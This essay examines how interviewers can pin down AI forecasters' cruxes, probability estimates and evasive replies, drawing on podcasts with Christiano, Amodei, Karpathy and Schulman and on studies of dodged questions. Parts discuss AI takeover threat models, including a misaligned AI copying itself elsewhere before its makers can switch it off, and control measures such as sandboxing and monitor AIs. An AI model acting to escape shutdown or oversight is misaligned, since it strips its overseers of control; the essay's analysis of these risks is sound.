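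Vague wording has a similar effect. In an interview published by 80,000 Hours, Luisa Rodriguez reminded Kokotajlo that China wakes up to the importance of AI at some point in the scenario, and asked why this hadn't happened yet. A dated scenario makes this kind of follow-up possible. But Kokotajlo replied that governments were already waking up, and that there are degrees of it. Almost any news would fit that answer. Rodriguez would have learned more by asking what China would be doing, or spending, once it had woken up.

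Erdil and Besiroglu had a deeper objection, which was that plans made now would become obsolete once events started. Besiroglu said that much of their disagreement with people like Kokotajlo came down to "the power of reason", or how much anyone can work out without contact with the real world. On that view, writing a detailed scenario is a poor way to learn about the future. Patel got a concrete answer by asking instead what they would need to see over the next few years to think they were wrong. Besiroglu said he would change his mind substantially if an AI could download a newly released game it had never seen and play it to the end, or if OpenAI's revenue reached $500 billion. Revenue of $100 billion would not change his mind, since he thought that fairly likely anyway.

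A host can also ask a guest to assume the disputed claim. Patel asked Besiroglu how likely an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be if AGI did arrive in 2027, and Besiroglu said "quite high". He had not changed his mind, but he reasoned that AGI that early would have come without a huge increase in computing power, so much of the progress must have come from better algorithms. Patel had thought of the date and the explosion as separate questions, and the answer showed that Besiroglu thinks both depend on computing power.

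Guests usually infer why an assumption came true, and a different reason can lead to a different answer. If Patel had said that AGI arrived in 2027 because companies had built far more data centres than anyone planned, Besiroglu might have said that software alone was unlikely to drive an explosion. Hosts therefore need to specify the cause as well as the date. They also need to do this when the guest would have to act in the scenario, as when Patel asked John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, to suppose that AGI came much sooner than expected, because a guest who can choose the cause will probably choose one that makes the decision easy.

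## Asking for probabilities, dates and what follows from them

Once a guest has described how events might unfold, a host can ask how likely each stage is and when it would happen. Two researchers who both call an AI catastrophe "a serious possibility" may mean 2% and 50%, and they could talk for an hour without noticing the difference if neither gave a number. A guest's numbers also have to be consistent. A chain of stages can't be likelier than its least likely stage, and a conclusion can't be likelier than a crux it depends on. If the numbers conflict, the host can ask the guest about the conflict.

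The number hosts usually ask for is P(doom), the guest's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. On its own, this number seldom shows what the guest's view depends on.

### What one P(doom) leaves out

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, has given several probabilities that could each be called his P(doom). *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows them as a nested breakdown. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. He gave a 20% chance that most people would die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, with 11 percentage points coming from takeovers and 9 from other causes, such as more destructive wars. He gave a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in those ten years, which also covers outcomes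 such as a permanent dystopia.

A host who asked Christiano for his P(doom) could have heard 11%, 20%, 22% or 46%, all from the same set of beliefs. Another guest who answered "20%" might have meant something very different.

Time spans cause similar trouble. Christiano's ten years begin when powerful AI arrives, so someone who shared his 20% but expected powerful AI in 2090 would give almost no chance to a catastrophe by 2050. Christiano's figures also allow for people's efforts to prevent a takeover. He gave about 15% to a takeover by the AIs that people build, as opposed to later AIs that those AIs build, but thought it would be more like 50% if nobody made any effort to avoid it. Two guests who agree completely can therefore give numbers that differ by a factor of about three if only one of them allows for those efforts.

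A host can separate outcomes such as takeover and extinction by asking what would happen after the event the guest has named. When Patel interviewed Christiano in 2023, he asked about a world in which AI takes over and people survive. Christiano put the chance that a takeover kills people at about 50%. He thought AIs would have only a weak incentive to kill everyone, because they could take nearly all of humanity's resources and military power without doing so. He also thought AIs with complicated motives would probably care slightly about people, and that sparing them would take few resources. Yudkowsky and others who treat takeover and extinction as nearly the same event would dispute this, and a single P(doom) would have hidden that disagreement.

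### Splitting the number into steps

Suppose a host interviews two guests. Guest A thinks there is a 20% chance of an AI takeover and Guest B thinks there is a 1% chance. The host asks each for the probability that AGI arrives by a certain date, that it is misaligned if it arrives, and that it takes over if it is misaligned.

| Step | Guest A | Guest B | A's figure divided by B's | Share of the gap |
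|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by the date | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 16% |
| Misalignment, given AGI | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 31% |
| Takeover, given misalignment | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 54% |
| All three | 0.20 | 0.01 | 20 | 100% |

The steps multiply, so A's total is 20 times B's because 1.6 × 2.5 × 5 = 20. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, which lets the host say how much of the gap comes from each step. The logarithm of 5 is about 1.61 and the logarithm of 20 is about 3.00, so the takeover step accounts for about 54% of the gap. (The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

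Adopting A's figure for takeover would raise B's total from 1% to 5%, while adopting A's figure for when AGI will arrive, which interviewers often ask about, would raise it only to 1.6%. The host should therefore ask B why they expect a misaligned AI to fail to take over nine times out of ten. B might answer that its makers would notice and switch it off, and A might reply that it would have copied itself elsewhere by then. Whether its makers could stop it in time is a much better candidate for a double crux than how worried A and B are.

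But no single step closes the gap. Even if B accepted A's view of takeovers, B would be at 5% and A at 20%. Lewis described this kind of disagreement, which rests on several considerations of different weight.

The method also reveals differences between guests who seem to agree. Guest C gives 0.25 for AGI by the date, 0.9 for misalignment and 0.9 for takeover, which multiply to about 20%, the same as A's total. But if AGI did arrive by the date, A would think a takeover 25% likely and C would think it 81% likely. C's total is low almost entirely because C doubts AGI will arrive by then, so news of faster progress should alarm C far more than A. A host who compared only the totals would miss this.

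The calculation can go wrong because A and B may define "misalignment" differently. If A uses the word only for AIs that actively seek power, and B uses it for any AI with somewhat wrong goals, A will naturally think takeover is more likely given misalignment. The host can check for this by multiplying each guest's probabilities for the last two steps, because the product doesn't depend on how either guest defines the word. The product is 0.25 for A and 0.02 for B, so the two steps together still account for about 84% of the gap.

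Logarithms also mislead when the probabilities are high. On a log scale, a move from 45% to 90% is the same size as one from 1% to 2%, although the first cuts the chance of avoiding the outcome from 55% to 10%. With a very pessimistic guest, an interviewer does better to ask what would have to happen for things to go well, and to split the probability of that instead.

Finally, a guest who has never thought about the steps before may make up numbers to be helpful. The shares in the table would then be unreliable, because they are calculated from the six figures.

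### Christiano's 15% and 40%

Patel's interview with Christiano shows how a host can use numbers that are partly made up, as Christiano kept saying his were. Patel asked when there would be an AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a vast structure that captures a star's energy. Christiano gave 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040, but said he had worked out these figures six or nine months earlier and hadn't revisited them. Patel said this seemed slower than what Amodei had told him. Christiano asked which figure Patel thought was too low, because the reasons behind each were different.

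Patel picked 2030. Christiano said that AIs were improving so quickly that it was hard to name anything they couldn't do soon, but that they had done too little useful intellectual work so far to give a trend to extrapolate. He added that an AI that was to build a Dyson sphere by 2030 would probably have to be doing human jobs within three or four years. Patel hadn't asked about the time between an AI that does human jobs and one that can build a Dyson sphere, but he noticed that these dates left only about two years. Christiano confirmed this and said that two years was probably long by the standards of Patel's guests.

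Patel then framed the question by the size of training runs instead of by year, and asked about models two generations after GPT-4. Christiano separated two sources of doubt. He thought it about 50% likely that such a model would be smart enough to do most human intellectual work. If it was, he thought it about 50% likely that companies would still need a lot of dull engineering before it could do people's jobs, such as collecting data on each job and changing how offices work.

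This was much more useful than "15% by 2030". Someone who expected AGI sooner could now say whether they were more confident about the models' intelligence or about how easily companies could put them to work. Christiano gave a reason for each half. He argued that how smart a model seems is a poor guide to whether it could automate research, and that training a model on long tasks is harder than training it to predict the next word, because each month-long attempt gives it only one result to learn from, whereas a page of text gives it hundreds.

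Patel also checked whether Christiano's component estimates fit his overall forecast. He asked how the figure for 2040 could be only 40% if the model had an even chance of being smart enough within four years. Christiano answered that he also had to allow for the engineering and for slowdowns, some of them deliberate. But he admitted that his component estimates suggested about 60% by 2040, and that he had "no idea" which figure he would endorse on reflection. The 40% probably dated from before ChatGPT or GPT-4. He later called the 40% "too sticky" and guessed that it should be higher.

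I think Patel found out which numbers Christiano was still using, though a listener might take the contradiction as a sign that the numbers were worthless.

The guest still believed the parts of the estimate and had reasons for them, but the total was left over from an earlier year. A host who had stopped at "40% by 2040" would have recorded a figure the guest no longer quite held.

When Patel asked what evidence would move his estimate to 20% or 60%, Christiano suggested watching how much economic value AIs produced. He thought that this would become a good guide once AIs were doing whole jobs, but that only a year or two might remain by then. His view therefore does only moderately well on the evidence test.

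Patel asked whether Christiano had found a crux with the researcher Carl Shulman, who had described a very fast takeoff in an earlier episode. Christiano guessed that Shulman gave about 60% to a scenario to which he gave 20% or 30%, though only Shulman could confirm the 60%. He traced part of the gap to whether doubling research effort, with the supply of chips held fixed, would at least double the efficiency of AI software. Past data gave some support for this, but researchers also kept getting more chips over that period, so software progress on a fixed supply would probably run into diminishing returns sooner. Christiano thought Shulman accepted this in principle, which would leave them disagreeing about the size of the adjustment. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed over nearly the same question two years later.

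### Asking what the guest does about it

Guests can state any probability without consequence, so hosts sometimes ask whether they act on it. Patel asked Christiano about his investments. Christiano had tried to sell most of the AI shares that might conflict with his policy work, but he still preferred TSMC, which manufactures advanced chips, to Nvidia, which designs them. He expected that if AI progress suddenly sped up, chip factories would be the hardest thing to build quickly, so existing ones would become enormously valuable, while better designs could replace Nvidia's. He said he had been betting against Nvidia since about 2016 and had been "destroyed on that bet". The question drew out a specific claim about what would limit AI progress and an admission of error, which guests seldom volunteer.

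Patel interviewed Amodei in February 2026 in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei was 90% confident that "a country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for a large population of AIs as able as Nobel Prize winners, would exist within ten years. He gave about 5% to disruptions such as an invasion of Taiwan, and about 5% to AIs failing to master work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He also had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take only one to three years.

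Patel asked why, in that case, Anthropic wasn't buying as much computing power as it could get. The work of that many geniuses would be worth trillions of dollars, yet Amodei had been telling journalists that his company spent more responsibly than its competitors. Patel thought this caution made more sense for someone who expected slower progress.

Amodei answered that he was fairly sure when the technology would arrive but much less sure when the revenue would. Customers have to approve, buy and learn to use a product, and cures for diseases have to go through trials and manufacturing. Trillions in revenue might follow the technology by one or two years, or at a stretch five, but companies have to commit to data centres a year or two ahead. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026 and had been growing roughly tenfold a year, which would take it to $1 trillion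 by the end of 2027. If Amodei bought computing power on that assumption and revenue reached only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. Fivefold annual growth would bring only $250 billion. Anthropic had therefore bought enough computing power for "pretty strong upside worlds" but not for continued tenfold growth, and Amodei accepted some risk that demand would exceed what it could serve.

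Amodei's purchases are therefore consistent with his stated probabilities. Suppose a huge order would gain Anthropic G if revenue came on time and lose it L if revenue came late. The order makes sense only if pG > (1 − p)L, where p is the chance that revenue comes on time. If bankruptcy is four times as bad as the extra growth is good, p has to be above 80%. A chief executive who saw an even chance of geniuses within three years, and expected revenue to lag behind them, would not place the order. So we can infer from the purchases that Amodei isn't close to certain about revenue in 2027, but not whether he puts the chance at 50% or 10%.

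What someone does can also have causes unrelated to the belief. Amodei, for example, pointed out that even if he ordered $10 trillion of computing power, nobody could produce it by mid-2027.

Still, Amodei revealed more by answering this question than he would have if asked for another date. His spending depends on the claim that revenue lags behind capability, and he would presumably spend more if it didn't. Patel denies the claim, at least as an explanation of why current models earn so little. He had earlier told Amodei that people used "diffusion", the slow spread of a technology through the economy, as an excuse when models couldn't do something. The claim is also testable. When Patel suggested that Amodei's position fitted someone who didn't expect trillions in revenue for another ten years, Amodei said that wasn't his view and that he found it hard to imagine trillions not arriving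 before 2030.

That is a crux for Anthropic's spending, but it doesn't affect Amodei's forecast of the technology. The forecast depends more on his belief, which he had defended half an hour earlier, that models trained on work that is easy to check will also become good at work that isn't.

Patel also suggested that he and Amodei might mean different things by "a country of geniuses". He said he would happily pay $5 trillion to run a real one, because if banks and drug companies were slow to hire the geniuses, they could start their own companies or do AI research. Amodei replied that extra computing power brings diminishing returns and that being wrong by a year would still be fatal. He didn't say whether his geniuses could earn money without waiting for customers, which would have settled whether the definitions differed.

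### Karpathy and 2% growth

In October 2025, Patel asked Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding members, whether true AGI would bring an intelligence explosion. Karpathy said yes, but added that it would be "business as usual" because the explosion had been under way for centuries. In the Dwarkesh Podcast transcript, Patel needs several attempts to find out what Karpathy means.

Karpathy said he had looked for computers and the iPhone in economic growth figures and couldn't find them, because each technology spread so slowly that it blended into the same curve. Patel saw that this could mean two things. Growth has risen from almost nothing to about 2% a year over the whole of history, so staying on the curve could mean a jump to 20%. But growth has stayed near 2% for the last two or three centuries, so staying on the curve could also mean no change. Patel asked which he meant, and Karpathy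 said he expected growth to stay "in the same pattern".

An economy that grows 2% a year is 22% larger after a decade, and one that grows 20% a year is more than six times as large. The two of them appeared to agree that an intelligence explosion was coming until Patel brought in the numbers.

They then argued for about five minutes. Patel said AGI would differ from earlier inventions because it would be labour itself, as if billions of talented people had joined the economy. Karpathy replied that computers had also replaced labour. Patel cited the Industrial Revolution, when growth rose from about 0.2% to 2%, and places such as Hong Kong and Shenzhen, which had grown by 10% or more for decades. Karpathy distrusted the records from before the Industrial Revolution and thought Patel was assuming a sudden jump. Patel denied this, saying the Industrial Revolution had no single decisive invention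 either. Karpathy ended by saying he understood the view but did not "intuitively feel" it.

In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objects that economic growth near 2% doesn't fit Karpathy's own definition of AGI, a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. He can't believe that such a system would leave growth at that level, even if it were limited to digital work. Mowshowitz concludes that Karpathy lacks a "defensible position", partly because Karpathy denies the premise that AGI will exist.

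There is some support for that in the transcript. Karpathy told Patel that he didn't expect to see a "fully general human in a box", and that AIs would do some things and fail at others. If that is his reason, he and Patel may agree about how AGI would affect the economy and disagree about whether true AGI will arrive soon. Patel could have found out by asking for a conditional number: "Suppose there were a billion AIs that met your definition. How fast would the economy grow?" If Karpathy answered 20%, the disagreement would be about the technology, and if he answered 2%, it would be about the economics.

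Karpathy had another possible defence that nobody brought up. He guessed that work people can do from home makes up only 10% to 20% of the economy. If AI took over 15% of all work at no cost over ten years, and the people it replaced were equally productive elsewhere, output would be 1/(1 − 0.15), or about 1.18 times what it would otherwise have been. That adds about 1.6 percentage points a year to growth. Mowshowitz cites a McKinsey estimate that knowledge work accounted for 31% of American workers in 2010. With that share, output would be 1.45 times as high, adding about 3.8 points a year. Both figures are far below growth of 20% a year. But the calculation leaves out new inventions and robots, which are most of what Patel expects the billions of AIs to produce.

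Mowshowitz suggests a different crux, whether technological progress will speed up at all. Karpathy expects AI to improve over the next decade at about the pace of the last one, and Mowshowitz finds that hard to believe when AI is already helping to build AI. The claim about pace passes the opponent test easily, and anyone can compare the two decades in 2035. It is less clear whether this is Karpathy's crux, since he told Patel he was willing to be convinced either way about growth.

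### How numbers become performances

Patel supplied the 2% figure in that exchange, and Karpathy accepted it. People's estimates tend to stay close to a number they have just heard, which psychologists call anchoring, so Karpathy's agreement is weaker evidence of his beliefs than a figure of his own would have been. Patel did better with Christiano, whom he asked for dates before mentioning Amodei's.

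Guests can anchor their audience too. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that people worried about AI often state only the lowest probability they consider reasonable. The low figure is easier to defend and enough to justify the work they want done, but readers remember it as the real estimate. One example in the thread is a 2017 summary by 80,000 Hours that put the risk of a severe catastrophe within a century at between 1% and 10%. A host who hears "at least 5%" should also ask for the highest figure the guest would defend.

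P(doom) has also become a way to show which camp one belongs to. By 2023, well-known people had publicly given figures from about 2% to more than 90%, and people who follow the subject can roughly tell someone's camp from their number. A guest may therefore round to their camp's usual figure. The host can ask for a probability that has no usual figure in any camp, such as the chance that a misaligned AI's makers would switch it off within a month. The host can also multiply the guest's probabilities for each step and see what the guest does if the result doesn't match their total. When Christiano's didn't match, he doubted his total. A guest who immediately adjusts the steps to get the original number back may be protecting it, though some people reasonably trust their overall impression more than any list of steps.

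Headlines then leave out the definitions behind the numbers. Christiano told another podcast that there was "maybe" something like a 10% to 20% chance of an AI takeover with many or most people dead. Al-Sibai's headline, *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, kept only the top of the range. Patel's description of his episode, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, gives Christiano's timelines as "40% by 2040, 15% by 2030" without mentioning the Dyson sphere or that Christiano had come to doubt the 40%.

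Something similar happened to Karpathy's best-known number, his estimate that AGI was at least a decade away. Fortune (2025) reported it as a "sobering assessment" that had shocked the technology world. But the estimate depends on a demanding standard. Willison (2025) pointed out in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that by an "agent" Karpathy means something like an employee or intern you could hire. The day before, Willison had accepted 2025 as the year of agents, using a different definition.

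The date also came without a probability. Four months later, Amodei gave a 90% chance that his "country of geniuses" would arrive within ten years, and both men could turn out to be right if it arrives in the ninth. They differ in what they expect before then, since Amodei gives a 50% chance that it arrives within the first three years. To compare their forecasts, a host would need to give both men the same definition and ask each by what year he thinks the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%.

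## Returning to a question the guest did not answer

When a host asks for a scenario or a number, guests often reply at length without giving one. The host then has to decide whether to ask again. Asking again may show that the guest has no answer, or it may draw out a good one. It can also waste time or push the guest into making something up.

In *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, a May 2024 interview, Patel kept returning to one question until he got most of an answer. At the time, Schulman led OpenAI's post-training, the stage that turns a model that imitates internet text into a helpful assistant.

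### What would a pause wait for?

Patel spent about a quarter of an hour getting to the question. He said that models could work coherently for about five minutes, and Schulman expected training on longer tasks to improve this a lot. Patel asked several times what would then stop a model from being as good as a human colleague. Schulman suggested a few things, such as taste and coping with ambiguity, but said he couldn't articulate the main weaknesses. Instead of pressing for a better list, Patel said that Schulman should then be planning for AGI very soon, and Schulman agreed that this would be reasonable.

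Supposing that AGI arrived within a year or so, Patel asked Schulman, "What's the plan?" Schulman said OpenAI would want to be careful, and might slow down training and deployment until it was pretty sure it could handle the system safely. This answer does badly on the dependence, opponent and evidence tests. Nobody opposes being careful, and almost anything a company did could count as slowing down a little.

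Patel asked what being careful would mean, since OpenAI presumably was careful already. Schulman now named three possible actions: not training an even smarter version, keeping the system in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), or limiting how widely the company deployed it. Some people would oppose these actions, and an outsider could check whether the company had taken them, so the answer does better on the opponent and evidence tests. But Schulman introduced them with "maybe", so it was unclear whether he was committed to any.

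Patel then made the scenario harder by supposing that AGI had turned out to be easier than expected, so other companies would soon have it too. He asked what OpenAI would be waiting for while it held back, and what every other company would be doing. Schulman said he didn't expect AGI the next year, though it could come in two or three years. Patel replied that this was still pretty soon. Schulman then said the companies would have to agree on limits, because otherwise each would be tempted to compromise on safety to stay ahead. Listeners now knew that his approach to being careful depended on what competitors did.

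Schulman still hadn't said what OpenAI would be waiting for. Patel asked what the companies would pause "until" and suggested that they might wait until they had worked out what was happening inside the model. Schulman instead listed things that companies could pause or avoid, which didn't answer the question. Patel asked a third time, and Schulman said, "I don't have a good answer to that."

Schulman said that a coordinated pause would be a pretty good scenario, because few organisations could afford to train the largest models, though he wasn't sure how long they could keep an agreement going. He thought they would be in an okay position. "Would we?" Patel asked, and said he didn't see what would happen next. Schulman then gave the condition Patel had been looking for. If the companies felt able to solve the technical problems of alignment well enough, they could deploy AIs that act as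 extensions of people's wills and that nobody could misuse catastrophically. So the pause would last until alignment was good enough, but he hadn't said how anyone would know when it was.

Patel asked what proof, or at least evidence, would look like. Schulman began by saying he hoped to avoid the situation. He would rather companies kept releasing slightly better models, checked that safety improved along with capability, and slowed down if things began to look scary. If there was a sudden jump, he couldn't give a generic answer, but he would want three kinds of protection:

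- tests in simulated deployments that are more likely to go wrong than the real one;
- a monitoring system, perhaps another AI, that watches the deployed AIs for signs of trouble;
- confidence in the model's own good behaviour and in its resistance to misuse, so that nobody relies on monitoring alone.

Patel asked how a company would notice a jump during training. Schulman said the company should run many evaluations of what the model could do and whether it might turn against people.

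### A missing plan and two possible cruxes

The exchange showed that Schulman had no worked-out plan for early AGI. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI's plans, because other people there led the work on controlling future systems, though Schulman took over that work soon afterwards. Patel could have asked who at the company would know the answer.

Schulman's lack of a plan doesn't by itself reveal a crux, because he might have thought early AGI unlikely, thought planning for it pointless, or thought it was someone else's job. His answers do suggest that one crux is whether progress will be gradual. If it is, each model gives companies a chance to test their precautions before the next one. If AI improves in a sudden jump, they lose that chance, and for that case Schulman could offer only a list of things he would want. His approach therefore depends on progress being gradual, which people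 who expect AI research to speed up enormously within a year deny. Companies can gather evidence on this by measuring how much each new model improves on the last.

Patel's scenario assumed that progress would not stay gradual, which may be why Schulman struggled to answer. When a host removes an assumption and a fluent guest has little to say, the guest's view may well rest on that assumption. The host can check by restoring it and asking, "If progress stays gradual, would you need a pause at all?" Schulman had already more or less said no, since he hoped companies would never have to lock everything down together.

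A second possible crux came up at the end, and Patel did not follow up on it. Schulman said that making sure training gave a model no reason to turn against people didn't seem like the hardest thing to do. He argued that a model trained to produce answers people approve of has no concern about anything else in the world. He allowed that a model carrying out a long series of actions with tools might do strange things on the way to its goal, but he found it hard to imagine why a model asked to write a small web application would want to take over the world first. He thought an instruction such as "make money" might be more dangerous.

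Many safety researchers think that almost any goal gives a sufficiently capable AI a reason to gain power. If this is true even of well-specified tasks, the danger begins in training, before the staged releases and monitoring that made up most of Schulman's answer. Researchers can also look for evidence by giving models long tasks and recording any steps that nobody asked for. The claim therefore does well on all three tests. Patel said he wanted to follow up on this point, but he then asked about the psychology of current models and never returned to the earlier point.

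An hour into the interview, Patel returned to the wider question of control, this time by asking what Schulman thought was most likely to happen. Schulman hoped that people would go on directing AIs and overseeing important decisions, even once AIs could run whole companies. Patel objected that a company that waited for human decisions would lose to one that didn't. Schulman said regulation would then have to require human involvement. Patel pointed out how many companies and countries there are, and asked what would happen if China didn't go along. Schulman answered that either every country or every provider of the models would have to agree.

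He then questioned whether AI-run companies would be better, since they might do well most of the time but occasionally malfunction badly in unusual situations. He said maybe it would be okay for AIs to run companies if they turned out to be better than people at everything, completely benevolent and easier to hold accountable. This was close to a crux because he had named conditions under which he would give up his view. Patel drew it out by raising a new difficulty with each question instead of repeating himself.

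Patel's last question was when AI would replace Schulman's own job. "Maybe five years," Schulman said. The answer would have been more useful an hour earlier, because Patel could then have asked about a plan for the date Schulman himself expected, and Schulman could not have blamed the difficulty on AGI arriving surprisingly early.

### Objecting once

Wiblin usually does almost the opposite. In the conversation published by 80,000 Hours, he said that when he argues against a guest's view, the guest very often just repeats it. So he objects once, lets the guest reply and leaves listeners to decide who is right. He doesn't need the last word, and he would rather use the time to find out what else an interesting guest thinks.

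Wiblin is right that arguments often go round in circles, as Patel's argument with Karpathy about economic growth did. But he was describing objections, and Patel mostly asked Schulman questions. Repeating an objection gives a guest who has already answered it little reason to say more, but a guest who hasn't answered a question still has something to add, even if only that they don't know. If Patel had followed Wiblin's rule after asking what OpenAI would be waiting for, listeners would have heard that companies should agree on limits, but would probably not have noticed that a pause needs some condition for ending it.

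Under Wiblin's rule, a crux can also stay hidden even when the guest replies to the objection. The first reply often restates the conclusion, and the host has to ask a further question, such as which step of the objection is false, to learn what the guest is relying on. This takes one more exchange and doesn't require the host to argue.

Wiblin mentioned another drawback. Because he doesn't say at the end that he is unpersuaded, some listeners assume he agrees. He was unsure what to do about this. If he said he still disagreed, he would feel rude not letting the guest respond, and the guest would probably repeat the argument. He hoped regular listeners would learn not to take his silence for agreement, but this doesn't help someone who hears only one episode.

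A host can get round the problem by ending with a question that states the disagreement: "So you expect companies to keep such an agreement, and I expect one of them to break it. Is that the main difference between us?" Listeners then know where the host stands, and the guest still gets the last word and may say that the difference lies elsewhere. A host can also write up remaining objections afterwards, as Patel did after interviewing Sutton, but the guest then cannot reply in the same episode.

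Wiblin may no longer follow his rule. When he interviewed Shah in December 2025, he pushed back on Shah's optimism and also asked what would change Shah's mind, which suggests he is now willing to go beyond a single objection. But one interview with a guest he knew well isn't enough to tell.

### Why listeners miss a dodge

Leaving the judgement to the audience works only if listeners notice when a reply doesn't match the question. *The Artful Dodger* (Rogers and Norton, 2011) reports four experiments on whether they do. In the first, 333 people watched a four-minute clip of a mock political debate. One speaker gave the same answer, about universal health care, in every version of the clip. Some viewers heard the moderator ask him about health care, and others heard a question about illegal drug use. Afterwards, viewers picked the moderator's question from four options, so guessing would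 be right 25% of the time.

Among viewers with no special instructions, 88% picked the right question when it had been about health care, but only 39% did when it had been about drugs. Of those told to notice how they felt about the speakers, 25% remembered the question about drugs, compared with 69% of those told to check whether the speakers answered the questions. Rogers and Norton concluded that people normally listen to decide whether they like and trust a speaker, which leaves them little attention for whether the reply is relevant.

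In the second experiment, 243 people listened to a recording of the debate. This time some of them heard the moderator ask about the War on Terror, a topic much further from health care than drugs. Of these listeners, 70% remembered the question, compared with 54% of those who heard the question about drugs. They also rated the speaker lower, at 2.75 out of 6 on a combined score for trust, liking, honesty and ability. He scored 3.28 after the question about drugs and 3.46 after the one about health care, a difference small enough to be due to chance. So listeners seem to rate a speaker who strays only slightly from the question almost as highly as one who answers it.

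In the third experiment, with 275 people, the speaker sometimes answered the right question but with pauses and "um"s. His rating was 2.78, compared with 3.24 when he fluently answered the wrong question. Struggling honestly with a hard question may therefore leave a worse impression than smoothly answering an easier one, which gives guests a reason to dodge. The speaker never admitted that he didn't know something, so it is hard to say how listeners would rate Schulman's admission.

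Patel asked Schulman how long to pause, and Schulman listed things to pause. The answer was close enough to the question that many listeners probably missed the difference. It would count as an evasion whether or not he meant it as one. Patel noticed, but Rogers and Norton, who studied only people watching a debate, say it is an open question whether someone taking part would do better. A host has more reason to notice, but is also trying to get on with the guest and think of the next question.

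In the fourth experiment, with 288 people, 88% of viewers remembered the moderator's question about drugs when its text stayed on the screen during the answer, compared with 39% when it didn't. Video podcasts could easily keep the question on screen too, and a host can get a similar benefit by writing it down and looking at it while the guest talks. But Rogers and Norton warn that a vague summary such as "the economy" might make a dodge easier. This part of Patel's episode is titled "Plan for AGI 2025", and all of Schulman's replies fit that heading, though they would not all fit "What would a pause wait for?"

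Readers have an advantage over listeners. In a preliminary test, Rogers and Norton had 48 people read the speaker's answer, and 94% correctly said it fitted a question about health care.

The experiments are only a rough guide to podcasts. People who choose a two-hour interview about AI probably care more about its content than people paid by a survey company to watch a mock debate. But in the first experiment, participants who had voted in the last presidential election were no better at noticing the dodge than those who hadn't, so interest in a subject may not help much.

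Rogers and Norton also point out that checking every reply for relevance could spoil a creative, wide-ranging conversation, such as the one that followed Filan's digression about measuring temperature. A host who remembers the question can let the guest wander and return to it afterwards.

### Ignorance, secrecy, misunderstanding and avoidance

Much of the research on non-answers concerns politicians. In 1993, Peter Bull and Kate Mayer classified the ways in which Margaret Thatcher and Neil Kinnock avoided replying in eight television interviews from the 1987 British election. Bull later found, across several studies, that politicians clearly answered 39% to 46% of the questions in televised interviews, while other people answered 70% to 89%. Most AI researchers presumably answer more like the other people, so a host has less reason to treat their vague replies as deliberate evasion, though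 the head of an AI company may answer more like a politician.

In *I Never Said That* (2024), Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues simplified such schemes so that people, and then software, could apply them to thousands of replies. They collected 3,445 questions and answers from 287 interviews with four US presidents and sorted the answers into clear replies, clear non-replies and ambivalent replies, with nine narrower labels under these three categories. Suppose someone asks whether you have seen their chocolates. "The children were in your room this morning" is ambivalent because it implies an answer without stating it. "You should not keep your chocolates all around the house" is also ambivalent, but because it deflects the question. "I don't know" is a clear non-reply.

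The people who labelled the answers almost always agreed on whether a reply was clear or openly refused to answer, but they agreed much less about which form an evasion took. Their agreement was 0.64 on the three broad classes and 0.48 on the nine labels, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. According to *SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), an entry in a contest that used these data, 31% of the presidents' answers were explicit, 21% dodged the question and only 3% claimed ignorance.

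The contest attracted 124 teams. Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) report in *SemEval-2026 Task 6* that the best system scored 0.89 out of 1 on the broad classes but only 0.68 on the nine labels, no better than the best system from 2024. Simpler systems tended to confuse claiming ignorance with declining to answer. The winning team first identified the form of a reply, then used it to judge whether the reply was clear. *PolERo* (2026) has since applied the scheme to 3,574 Romanian examples, so researchers can begin to check whether it works outside American politics.

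The scheme deliberately says nothing about intent. "I don't know" gets the same label whether it is true or an excuse, and someone reading a transcript often has no way to tell. A host can find out more by asking another question, but the best one depends on why the guest didn't answer:

| Why the guest didn't answer | What the host can ask | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| They don't know | "What would you need to find out, and who might know?" | A specific gap, or a person who could fill it |
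| They can't say | "Can you not discuss this, or has nobody decided it?" | Whether an answer exists |
| They misunderstood | The same question with an example, saying which part is still open | A direct answer |
| They would rather not say | A choice between two definite answers, both of them respectable | A choice, or another change of subject |

The host should first restate the question, which takes little time and doesn't accuse the guest. Suppose that of 100 guests who don't answer, 40 don't know the answer, 30 misunderstood the question, 20 are keeping something secret and 10 are avoiding the question. A clearer version might get an answer from all 30 who misunderstood and an "I don't know" from half of the 40 who don't know, settling 50 cases. Restating it again would help less, because 30 of the remaining 50 guests are keeping a secret or avoiding the question. The host should then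 ask about secrecy directly or offer the guest a choice.

Patel's restatements ruled out misunderstanding, since Schulman's third reply showed that he knew what Patel was asking. Schulman most likely didn't know the answer. He volunteered that OpenAI's understanding was rudimentary, and people avoiding a question seldom admit that they have no good answer. But Patel never asked whether OpenAI had a plan that Schulman couldn't discuss, so Schulman may have been keeping one secret.

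Guests who can't discuss their employer can often still talk about the field. When Schulman said "we", he sometimes meant OpenAI and sometimes all the companies that train the largest models. The interviewer could have cleared this up by asking whether pausing until alignment was good enough was company policy or Schulman's own hope. If he couldn't comment on the policy, he could still have said what any company ought to do.

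Of the reasons a guest might not answer a question, avoidance is the hardest to establish, because a guest who keeps changing the subject may just find another subject more important. Amodei didn't say whether his AI geniuses could earn money without waiting for customers. Patel could have asked, "Could they earn a trillion dollars without any existing company hiring them, or not?" Amodei could have defended either answer, and a change of subject would have been some evidence of avoidance.

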